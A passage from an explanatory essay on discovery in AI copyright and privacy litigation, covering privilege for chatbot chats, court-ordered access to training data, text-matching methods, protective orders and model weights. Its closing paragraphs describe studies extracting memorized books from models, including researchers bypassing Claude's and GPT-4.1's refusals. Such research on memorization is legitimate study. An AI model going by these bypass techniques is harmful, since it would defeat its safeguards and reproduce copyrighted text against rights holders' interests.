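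In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered Heppner's chats with Claude. He found that the chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, and because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. He considered it a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice, but decided that Heppner had not sought it from Claude. He denied work-product protection because the documents were not "prepared by or at the behest of counsel" and did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them. He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent.

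Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats that remark as an invitation to lawyers. The National Law Review goes further and argues that either different privacy terms for Claude or direction from counsel would change the analysis. The argument about privacy terms is doubtful. Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being a lawyer "alone disposes" of the claim, so a confidential business account would not have saved it. His point about privacy policies is his least convincing, since email providers reserve similar rights to disclose data and clients still email their lawyers in confidence.

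On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a Detroit magistrate judge protected another litigant's chats. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the defendants wanted everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused their request on several independent grounds. The defendants had asked after discovery closed, and Patti found the material irrelevant or, if marginally relevant, disproportionate. Patti also held that it was work product, which a person without a lawyer may claim, and that Warner had not waived this protection by using ChatGPT, because chatbots are "tools, not persons". Patti did not rule on whether attorney-client privilege could cover such chats.

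The outcomes are compatible. Rule 26(b)(3), which governs civil cases, protects documents prepared by a "party or its representative", and Warner was preparing her own case. Heppner faced criminal charges and had lawyers. Rakoff held that work-product protection never applied, although the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association describes the ruling as holding that using Claude waives the protection.

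The reasoning does conflict on whether work-product protection covers what a party prepares without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff expressly rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision that had protected such work. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his ruling surprising. It is hard to reconcile with the text of the civil rule, so courts are likely to confine it to criminal cases. Justice Fischer distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case when she protected Recchio, who was also representing himself. *Morgan v. V2X*, a March 2026 decision in Colorado, reached a similar result for another litigant without a lawyer.

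A June 2026 ruling in Texas conflicts with *Heppner* more directly because the user was an executive whose company was a party. Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations privately and held that they were work product under Texas rules. Foley & Lardner (2026) reports that he agreed with *Warner* and expressly departed from *Heppner*. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also ordered the executive to identify every document from the other side that he had given ChatGPT, including those under a protective order. Protection for the chats therefore does not excuse a user who broke a promise to keep the opponent's documents confidential.

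Prompts written by lawyers get the strongest protection, but courts have not always shielded them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors attached ChatGPT's answers to their copyright complaint, and OpenAI demanded the rest of the tests the authors' lawyers had run, including failed ones. In June 2024, a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand them over, treating the tests as facts. He reasoned that OpenAI could not recreate them without the original prompts and account settings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025).

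Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order in August. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because they contained the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). The plaintiffs had waived protection only for what they disclosed in the complaint. To obtain more, OpenAI had to show that the lawyers' thinking was at issue and that its need was compelling, and it had shown neither. *Tremblay* does not conflict with *Heppner*, because Rakoff's test also protects what lawyers prepare.

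### The proposal for an AI privilege

The work product doctrine protects only material prepared for litigation, so it doesn't cover what someone tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage. In June 2025, weeks after Judge Wang's preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" and argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July he warned that users treat ChatGPT as a therapist without the legal confidentiality they would have with a real one, and that their chats could become evidence. In September he wrote that OpenAI was urging policymakers to adopt such protection. He accepted exceptions, including threats to someone's life.

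The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients will not speak frankly if their words may be used in court, and that much of the evidence the privilege excludes would never have existed without it. The same could be true of conversations with chatbots. Fairness is another argument, since people who cannot afford a lawyer may ask ChatGPT the sensitive legal questions that others can ask a lawyer in private.

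Ira Robbins, a law professor whose essay against an AI privilege Rakoff quoted, replies that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and faces discipline. Chatbots have no license that could be revoked. A legislature could address this by imposing duties of confidentiality on AI companies, but those duties would have to limit the use of chats for training. *Jaffee*'s reasoning is also weaker here, because hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege. Some would surely say less if they knew that a court could read their chats, but nobody has shown how many.

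A privilege for chatbot conversations could keep evidence from some plaintiffs in the injury suits. Privileges normally belong to the client or patient, so OpenAI could not have used one to withhold Adam Raine's chats from his parents once they represented his estate. But in the suits by Suzanne Adams's estate and the Tumbler Ridge survivors, the user was the killer. Unless the law made an exception, the killer's representatives could withhold the best evidence of what ChatGPT had told the killer.

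As a narrower reform, Congress could state that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Civil litigants would then have to seek chats from the user, who could object, because an AI company could not hand them over in response to a civil subpoena. The chats would remain available as evidence in ordinary disputes. Congress would need to add an exception for suits against the AI company, or the Act could prevent a victim's family from seeing the conversations its case depends on.

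## Inspection and production: two ways of opening the training data

Training data raises fewer privacy problems than chat logs, but there is far more of it, and AI companies regard its contents as a trade secret. A court can give the other side access by inspection, in which that side's experts search the data on machines the company controls, or by production, in which they search a copy on machines they choose.

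The table compares the news plaintiffs' inspection of OpenAI's data, which began in October 2024, with Midjourney's production to the film studios, which a Los Angeles magistrate judge approved in September 2026.

| | Inspection at OpenAI | Production by Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the computer | OpenAI | The studios' outside lawyers and experts |
| Who chooses the search tools | The plaintiffs request software, and OpenAI decides whether to install it | The studios |
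| Who pays | OpenAI supplied the machines, and the plaintiffs paid their own lawyers and experts | The two sides split the cost of transfer and storage |
| What the owner can observe | Which software the experts want, when they work, and signs of what they are running | Nothing once the copy has arrived |

### The OpenAI sandbox

OpenAI first agreed to let outsiders view its training data in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the California authors' suit. Under the terms reported in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the authors' lawyers and experts would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a secured computer with no internet or network connection. They had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into them. Agarwal (2024),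 in *OpenAI Data is to be Inspected in Copyright Cases Following Lawsuits*, adds that OpenAI would supervise the transfer of notes each day and visitors could not use phones or cameras. A magistrate judge adopted the agreed protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

The news plaintiffs reached a similar arrangement in New York after a longer dispute. In February 2024 The Times asked OpenAI for documents about its use of the newspaper's articles in training. OpenAI replied that it would let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the offer did not cover the smaller datasets that companies use to adjust a model afterwards (fine-tuning).

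At a hearing on September 12, OpenAI told Judge Wang that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. The News Plaintiffs now allege that this was false and that OpenAI concealed search tools it had. Judge Wang called the proposed arrangement "a very, very tightly controlled environment" and a "sandbox", and ordered the parties to set it up. The plaintiffs' experts had to travel to a room in San Francisco, where the law firms representing The Times and the Daily News group had no offices.

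The two sides agreed on a protocol on October 4 and were soon arguing about how it worked. In a joint letter of November 1, filed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation, et al* (2024), the plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and many hours without access. They said OpenAI had refused some of their software, installed other packages late or wrongly, and shut down searches that were already running. They had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and were "nowhere near done", although they had already found millions of their works.

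OpenAI blamed the disruptions on the plaintiffs' consultants, who it said had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches. It wrote that the problems stopped once the consultants learned to manage the machine's resources. OpenAI also rejected the name "sandbox". It said it had arranged several hundred terabytes of text for the plaintiffs' exclusive use, built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and installed hundreds of tools. It complained that the plaintiffs had also requested software for maps and audio, and some programs that did not exist.

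Both accounts could be partly true. A bad search may have jammed the file system, and OpenAI may also have been slow to install software. OpenAI's explanation suggests how much the owner can observe during an inspection. After investigating and getting information from the consultants, OpenAI knew enough about their searches to call them malformed.

The deeper disagreement was about who should search the training data. The plaintiffs had given OpenAI the titles, authors, web addresses and full text of their articles, and wanted it to state which articles it had used to train each model family from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs' formal requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. It argued that Rule 34 let it offer the data for inspection as it ordinarily kept it.

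The plaintiffs had the better argument on efficiency. Finding 20 million articles takes the same computation whoever does it, but OpenAI already knew how it had organized the data. If OpenAI had run the search, as they proposed, the plaintiffs would have relied on the defendant to look for evidence against itself, and would still have needed some access to check the results.

### The erasure of November 2024

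TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* quotes a November 20 letter in which the plaintiffs said their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data in the first weeks of November. They told the court that on November 14, OpenAI engineers had erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one of two dedicated virtual machines.

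OpenAI recovered most of the material, but not the folder structure or the file names. The plaintiffs said that without those, they could not determine where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. A recovered file might list a matching article, but the file's name or folder may have been the only record of which dataset the match came from. The plaintiffs said they had to redo a week of work, and that they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional.

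On November 22, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had deleted any evidence. They said the plaintiffs had asked for a configuration change to one machine, and that this change removed the folder structure and some file names from one hard drive. They said the drive was meant only as a temporary cache, which implies that the plaintiffs should not have kept results there. The lawyers saw "no reason to think that any files were actually lost". By late November the two sides were arguing over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or merely reformatted it, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024).

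Both sides agree that the folder structure disappeared when OpenAI changed the machine, but they dispute whose fault it was and how much the loss mattered. Neither side suggested that any training data was lost, so the plaintiffs could repeat their searches. The harm was the cost of a week's expert work. The episode also showed that inspection leaves the searchers' results on their opponent's computer, where a mistake by either side can destroy them.

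The plaintiffs cited the erasure as further proof that OpenAI should search its own data. They say they then had to spend another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. This hybrid arrangement spares the plaintiffs the technical work, but they must tell OpenAI what they are looking for and trust it to run each search faithfully. They are now asking the court to make OpenAI pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox.

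### Copies of OpenAI's and Midjourney's data

OpenAI has also had to hand over copies. In the California authors' case, a judge ordered it on January 27, 2025 to produce the complete English Colang dataset, which it had used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had already produced two other datasets, LibGen 1 and 2, but from English Colang it had offered only documents of 20,000 words or more. That cutoff would have included most complete novels but excluded books stored chapter by chapter.

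OpenAI argued that copying the full dataset would be burdensome and would put it on a less secure system. The judge ordered the full copy anyway, but let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications secret. The parties also had to file an updated security protocol under seal, so outsiders cannot compare its safeguards with those of the room in San Francisco.

Midjourney's data is harder to copy because it consists of images and video. In a separate suit by artists, the company objected that its datasets totaled petabytes and that one petabyte was roughly equal to 500 billion pages of text, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025). At ten gigabits a second, one petabyte takes about nine days to transfer.

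PayAuthors summarizes the steps of the protocol that Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved in the studios' case on September 29, 2026:

1. Midjourney identifies every storage location that holds the image and video datasets behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model. It confirms in writing that those locations hold all the data.
2. It copies everything into Google Cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and that is isolated from Midjourney. The copy includes captions, metadata (descriptive records attached to the files) and any embedding vectors that Midjourney kept.
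3. It provides a manifest and a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that it excluded nothing. A named person must sign the declaration, and the studios can question that person in a deposition.

Whether the owner allows inspection or produces a copy, it decides what counts as all the data, and the other side cannot easily tell what is missing. The last step of the protocol makes one identifiable person answer for that decision. In return, Midjourney's duty to produce the datasets ends once it complies. The protocol does not cover versions 1 to 3.

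The arrangement began when the studios sent Midjourney a written question. Rule 33(d) lets a company answer such a question by opening its records if finding the answer would be about equally burdensome for either side. Midjourney chose that option in November 2025, so the studios have to do the searching. OpenAI had relied on similar reasoning in New York, but the plaintiffs there had to search on OpenAI's machines.

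The artists suing Midjourney obtained less. Their complaint alleged copying from datasets released by LAION, an organization that publishes lists of image addresses with descriptive data. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make Midjourney produce other training datasets because the artists' copyright claims covered only the LAION material (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, 2025).

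The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that their works were a tiny part of its training data, and wanted all of the data to rebut this. Judge Cisneros replied that fair use analysis compares the amount taken with the whole original work, not with the training set. She let them renew the request if they could explain concretely how the other datasets' contents would rebut fair use. A plaintiff who drafts a complaint around one known dataset may therefore be denied access to the others.

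### The text of Anthropic's pirated books

The music publishers suing Anthropic wanted evidence that it had downloaded books containing their lyrics. On September 8, 2025, Judge van Keulen gave the company three days to produce the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). LibGen and PiLiMi (the Pirate Library Mirror) are shadow libraries. Extracted text is the wording that a program recovers from a book file such as a PDF.

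Anthropic also had to hand over unredacted briefs from *Bartz*, the authors' case against it, and give a sworn supplementary answer to one written question. The judge put off the publishers' broader request for all documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent until the district judge decided whether the publishers could add claims about it.

Anthropic has faced both methods, because the authors in *Bartz* had to view its datasets on its premises, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted. The publishers' demand for a copy was modest because it covered only two book collections. They could search the copy for their lyrics without Anthropic learning which songs they looked for.

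### How an expert finds a work in trillions of words

Suppose a dataset holds 300 terabytes of text, or about 50 trillion words. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second needs three and a half days to read it once, so searching for 20 million articles one at a time would take roughly 190,000 years. The expert instead indexes all the articles and reads the dataset once, checking each passage against the index. At this scale, a carelessly written search can easily use up a machine's resources.

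The easiest method is to match web addresses. Many datasets record the address of each page, so a program can quickly count the pages from a newspaper's site. This misses copies of the newspaper's articles on other sites, as well as documents whose addresses the company discarded. It can also overcount. The two main LAION datasets list addresses and metadata for 400 million and 5.85 billion images, but a company may not have managed to download every image listed.

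An exact string search looks for a character-by-character match to a distinctive sentence on any site. It misses the sentence if the text has a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one, a line break or a scanning error. Experts reduce these failures by converting both texts to lower case and removing punctuation, but the search still misses the sentence if a single word has changed.

Matching overlapping word sequences, the n-gram method that OpenAI proposed for its chat logs, tolerates such changes. The program cuts each article into every possible run of, say, five words and looks for those runs in the dataset. Take this invented sentence:

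> The council voted late on Tuesday to close the bridge for repairs.

The sentence "The council voted late on Tuesday to close the bridge for repairs" has 12 words and therefore eight five-word sequences, from "the council voted late on" to "close the bridge for repairs". If another site copies the sentence but changes "Tuesday" to "yesterday", five of the eight sequences no longer match and three still do. If a third site rewrites it as "Officials will shut the bridge for repairs after a late vote on Tuesday", none match.

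| Length of sequence | Sequences in the original | Found in the edited copy | Found in the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 words | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 words | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An edited article is much easier to detect than an edited sentence. An 800-word article has 796 five-word sequences, and ten changed words can break at most 50 of them, so about 94 percent still match. As with chat logs, the method misses translations and thorough rewriting. Short sequences also match common phrases, so the expert has to require either a long unbroken run or a large share of matching sequences. The expert also can't tell from a match whose copy the company took, because if 50 newspapers printed the same wire-service report, all 50 versions match.

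Near-duplicate detection compares whole documents. The usual score, Jaccard similarity, is the number of word sequences two documents share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. With five-word sequences, the original sentence and its edited copy share 3 out of 13, or 23 percent.

Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long, so experts estimate the score with a method called MinHash. The computer assigns each sequence a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number from each document. Each of the 13 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents share 3 of them, so their smallest numbers match with a probability of 3/13. The share of matches across 200 different numberings estimates the similarity to within about six percentage points.

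This method handles short excerpts poorly. If a 2,000-word page quotes 100 words from an 800-word article, the two documents score less than 4 percent, even though the quotation is exact. Word-sequence matching would find the quotation.

Text searches cannot find a picture whose caption does not describe it, so the embedding vectors in the Midjourney protocol are useful. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that a model computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. If the studios' experts know which model Midjourney used, they can compute the vector of a film still of Darth Vader and retrieve the images with the closest vectors. The results will also include fan drawings and photographs of people in costume, and someone will have to sort them by eye.

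### Why different versions of the data give different counts

A company usually starts with a raw download, such as a crawl of the web or a copy of a shadow library. It then filters out spam, duplicates and poor material, and mixes the filtered sets in chosen proportions, so it may train the model on some documents several times and on others not at all.

Suppose a raw download contains 30 copies of a newspaper article, one from the newspaper's own site and 29 from sites that copied it. The duplicate filter keeps one of those 29, and the company trains on it twice. A search for the newspaper's web address finds one copy in the raw download and none in the filtered set. A search for word sequences from the article finds 30 copies in the raw download, one in the filtered set and two passes in the final mix.

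All of these counts are correct, and more than one can matter in court. The raw download is better evidence of how many copies the company made, and the final mix is better evidence of what the model learned from. The *Bartz* court, for instance, ruled separately on the downloaded library and on the training. A lyric in Anthropic's LibGen files would show that the company had downloaded it, but would not show that any public version of Claude had learned from those files, and Anthropic denies that any did.

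Plaintiffs have had to ask courts for information about the stages in between. In a joint letter of December 2025 in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), the artists complained that Midjourney would not explain how it had filtered the LAION collections into "a dataset of desirable images". They asked the court to make the company identify each filter, its origin and function, the datasets and model versions it had been used on, and the thresholds for keeping an image. Midjourney's documents mention separate "v5 pretrain filters" and "v5 fine-tune filters", so an image that failed one may have passed the other.

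The artists argue that the choices matter legally as well as technically. They allege that Midjourney used a watermark filter to identify likely copyrighted images and then trained on them anyway. Midjourney called this "exactly wrong". It also argued that the artists' original question never mentioned filters and that they could ask a new one. The public copy of the letter redacts what the watermark filter did.

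Courts sometimes order disclosure of data from one stage of training but not another. In *Kadrey*, the court ordered Meta to disclose fine-tuning datasets because portions of copyrighted books might have ended up in them, but found that producing the raw data would be unduly burdensome because of its size, according to Debevoise. The plaintiffs could therefore check what had reached the fine-tuning datasets but could not search all the raw data.

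Google has resisted a demand from artists for several more datasets by arguing that all but one were never used to train the models at issue, according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*. Google also said it would have to locate the datasets and convert them into formats that people can review. Conversion can be necessary because a company may store training text as tokens, numbers that represent words or parts of words. Searching the converted text could not show whether Google is right about which datasets it used, so an expert would need the code and run records that connect each dataset to a model.

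## Trade secrecy and security: source code and model weights

The code and run records that connect a dataset to a model are usually trade secrets, and so are the model's weights. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Secrecy alone does not entitle the owner to withhold it from discovery.

### How judges weigh secrecy against need

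In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the US Supreme Court noted that trade secrets have no absolute privilege in discovery. Under Rule 26(c), the owner must first show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosing it could cause harm. The requesting side must then show that the information is relevant and necessary to its case. If both succeed, the judge weighs the harm against the need and can order disclosure with conditions.

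In 1985, a federal judge in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formula to the lawyers and experts of bottlers who argued that their syrup contracts also covered diet Coke. The company refused. Under Rule 37, a judge can respond to such a refusal by treating disputed facts as established, so an owner can keep its secret if it accepts losing on those facts.

Disclosure can do the most harm when the requesting side competes with the owner. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a rival's trade secrets. The lawyer also advised the company on its business and could not be expected to forget the secrets while doing so. The order still let an outside consultant study the material.

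In *X Corp. v. Apple*, X Corp. and xAI, an OpenAI competitor that develops the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI over the exclusive arrangement that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. They requested OpenAI's source code in case the defendants argued that Apple could not feasibly have added Grok as well. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied the request on January 22, 2026. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and the request disproportionate even if the code were relevant. He wrote that he would require the requesting side to show it had tried to get the information elsewhere before he ordered a company to produce anything so sensitive. OpenAI had already produced technical documents describing the interfaces in question and had offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code as evidence.

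Copyright plaintiffs have a stronger case for access to source code. A novelist does not develop competing models, and the code that filtered the training data is directly relevant to how the company used the novel. In *Kadrey* and in the artists' suit against Stability AI and Midjourney, the reported disputes over source code were about the terms of access.

### The levels of confidentiality

The protective order in the authors' cases against OpenAI is typical. The parties agreed on its terms, and Judge Wang signed it on March 19, 2025. The table summarizes who on the receiving side may see each kind of material under the order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order*, 2025).

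| Label | Intended for | Who on the receiving side may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Nonpublic business information | Outside lawyers, in-house lawyers, experts, and officers or employees who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive material whose disclosure risks serious harm | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers and experts |
| Outside counsel's eyes only | Contracts with third parties, drafts and negotiations | Outside lawyers and experts |
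| Source code | Code, and detailed descriptions of algorithms or software structure | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts |

Witnesses, court staff and some others may also see parts of this material. Any party can challenge a label, and the order does not entitle anyone to file a document under seal.

An expert who wants to read OpenAI's source code must give five business days' notice and use a computer with no network connection. The computer stays at OpenAI's offices, its lawyers' offices or another place both sides accept. The expert cannot bring a phone into the room and may take notes but not copy code into them. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorized recording or copying. The expert can request printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages. Recipients must keep the printouts in a locked area and log everyone who inspects the code.

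The order also requires the plaintiffs to check whether experts have worked for or advised a direct competitor of OpenAI before showing them anything in the three most restricted categories. A direct competitor is any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public, so a large share of the people who understand these systems have such ties. These experts can still see the material if the plaintiffs disclose their names and the reasons, and OpenAI does not file an objection within ten days.

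Judges adjust these terms when the restrictions interfere with the other side's work. In *Kadrey*, Meta wanted to limit the plaintiffs to five paper copies of its source code and require them to request any more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the cap because the plaintiffs would already have to lock up the copies and record who had inspected the code. The court was also concerned that the requests would involve Meta in the plaintiffs' work with their experts.

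A company can also overuse the strictest confidentiality labels, which keeps the plaintiffs from seeing the evidence. The music publishers suing Anthropic made this complaint, and in May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California lowered many of Anthropic's labels. The court downgraded prompts and answers to "confidential" but allowed some metrics and details of training data to remain "attorneys' eyes only."

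Protective orders usually limit how lawyers may use the evidence as well as who may see it. The order in *Concord* allows the parties to use confidential material "only for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". According to Anthropic's *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025), the publishers believed that they could consult this material while preparing another lawsuit, as long as the new complaint did not disclose or rely on it. Anthropic feared that the publishers' lawyers would use a confidential list of songs to find new clients and new claims.

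The publishers relied on *Dual-Deck* (1993), in which an appeals court refused to read a protective order so literally that lawyers would need "total amnesia" after every case. Anthropic answered that lawyers may remember what they learned in a case but may not search the files for material to use in the next one. That distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because nobody outside a law firm can easily tell whether its lawyers relied on memory or searched the files. Anthropic admitted that it could not identify a specific violation in the preparation of new claims, which it blamed on the publishers' refusal to answer its questions. The publishers filed their second suit against Anthropic the following month.

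### Fox's license with Meta

A defendant's files can also expose a third party's secrets to plaintiffs. Fox licensed multimedia content, not books, to Meta for AI training. In October 2026 it asked Magistrate Judge Hixson to shield the license and the negotiations from authors and publishers suing Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026). The plaintiffs had agreed to accept redacted versions, but Fox says Meta sent them unredacted copies by mistake. The plaintiffs set those copies aside but declined to destroy them.

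Fox argues that the license price is competitively sensitive and that the material is irrelevant under Judge Hixson's September 10 order, which denied the plaintiffs' request for licensing evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. The plaintiffs reply that these are Meta's own documents and that Meta never objected to producing them. They want the price as evidence of willfulness and as a measure of what Meta saved by "pirating" their works. Willfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 a work. The plaintiffs offered to restrict the license to attorneys' eyes only and to let the judge read it privately first. Judge Hixson had not ruled when PayAuthors reported the dispute on October 7.

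The September order does not clearly settle the question, because it rejected licensing evidence as proof of market harm, and the plaintiffs now want the price for a different purpose. But their need for it looks modest, because what Meta paid for multimedia content is weak evidence of what it would have paid for a book. If the judge allows disclosure, the outside-counsel category in the OpenAI order would suit the license better than the plaintiffs' offer, because that order's attorneys' eyes only label would let designated in-house lawyers see the price, including lawyers for publishers that might negotiate their own licenses with Meta.

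### What courts have granted for models

No public court order appears to have required an AI company to hand over the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Some plaintiffs don't need such an order. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the authors suing it can download them, whereas OpenAI keeps its weights secret.

The closest order comes from the artists' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney and others in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The artists proposed rules for producing "Model Data", with examples of possible formats. In the *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), Magistrate Judge Cisneros told the parties to discuss how the companies should produce such data, "if any", and added that the companies did not have to use the formats in the examples. The order does not say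 that Model Data means weights.

The same order shows that existing categories fit weights poorly. The artists defined source code as "human readable" instructions, which would exclude weights because they are billions of numbers. Judge Cisneros chose the companies' broader definition, which also covers formulas and specifications that describe software in detail. The order in the authors' case against OpenAI uses almost the same words, and neither definition mentions weights. A company could argue that weights are part of a formula. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' case compares them to "coefficients in a highly complex math equation". If that argument failed, the attorneys' eyes only label would apply, which does not require an offline computer.

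Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have obtained access to running models. Ars Technica reported in November 2024 that OpenAI had proposed letting an expert for the news plaintiffs examine technical materials in a secured room and query the models through an API. OpenAI wanted to cap free queries at $15,000 worth, measured at retail prices, and charge half price after that. The Times said its tests would require $800,000 worth of queries, and that providing them would cost OpenAI far less than the retail price.

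According to OpenAI's summary-judgment memorandum in the news cases (2026), experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis eventually used more than 250 million prompts. They tested GPT models that are not available to the public and configurations that OpenAI offers only through the API.

| Case | What the plaintiffs sought | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| News plaintiffs v. OpenAI | Tests of the models | Queries to running models, including nonpublic ones |
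| Authors v. OpenAI | Source code | Terms for reading it on an offline computer |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Rules for producing "Model Data" | An order to discuss the matter |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Source code | Terms without Meta's cap on paper copies |
| *X Corp. v. Apple* | OpenAI's source code | Nothing |

### What weights add to ordinary use of a chatbot

A language model produces text one token at a time, using its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In OpenAI's illustration, after the words "drink red wine with", the model might give "chicken" 35 percent and "beef" 20 percent. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

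A person using a chatbot sees only the tokens it picked. An expert who can run the model directly can supply a passage from a newspaper and read off the probability of each token in it, given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would produce the passage word for word:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table shows the result for a 50-token passage, or roughly 38 English words, assuming every token has the same probability. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed for the model to produce the passage once.

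| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | 70,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000000000000009 | 1.1 quadrillion |

Even with a probability of 0.9 for each token, the model would nearly always depart from the text somewhere. A single unexpected word can also make a passage improbable when the model has learned almost all of it. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and one has 0.05, the passage has a probability of only 0.03.

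Calculating a passage's probability directly is far more efficient than prompting the model repeatedly. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, or 2,600 passages of 50 tokens. If the model has a 0.005 probability of producing each passage, an expert would have to try each one about 580 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, or about 1.5 million prompts for the whole book. With access to the probabilities, the expert needs one calculation per passage. Some APIs report probabilities for tokens that the model itself generates, but the expert needs them for a text chosen in advance.

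Direct access to the weights also helps an expert get around the chatbot's safeguards. Companies train models to refuse requests to continue a novel, for example, and can add filters that block copied passages. The weights may still contain enough information to reproduce the novel, so an expert who sees only the chatbot's answers cannot always tell whether the model learned it. With the weights, the expert can also keep testing a model after the company has withdrawn it or changed the product.

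A high probability for a passage, like a chatbot's answer, does not prove that the company copied the plaintiff's edition, because other websites may have quoted the passage. A predictable passage, such as a standard legal notice, may have a high probability even if the model was not trained on that copy. Experts can test for predictability by running the same calculation on similar text published after the model's training ended. If the plaintiff's articles score much higher than comparable new ones, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

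### Experiments on memorized books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights, in more than 3,000 experiments. They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the book's exact words. They repeated this along the whole text to find which parts the model had memorized.

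Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books in full, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only that book's first few words, it could reproduce nearly all of the text almost word for word.

In an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 books, the same model had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. The figure was 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the suit against Meta. This is a demanding standard, because an even chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 98.6 percent per token. A model can memorize one author's work and retain almost nothing of another's, so it is hard to generalize from a famous book to the others in a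 class action.

*Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models without access to their weights: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked for more. Gemini and Grok complied directly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

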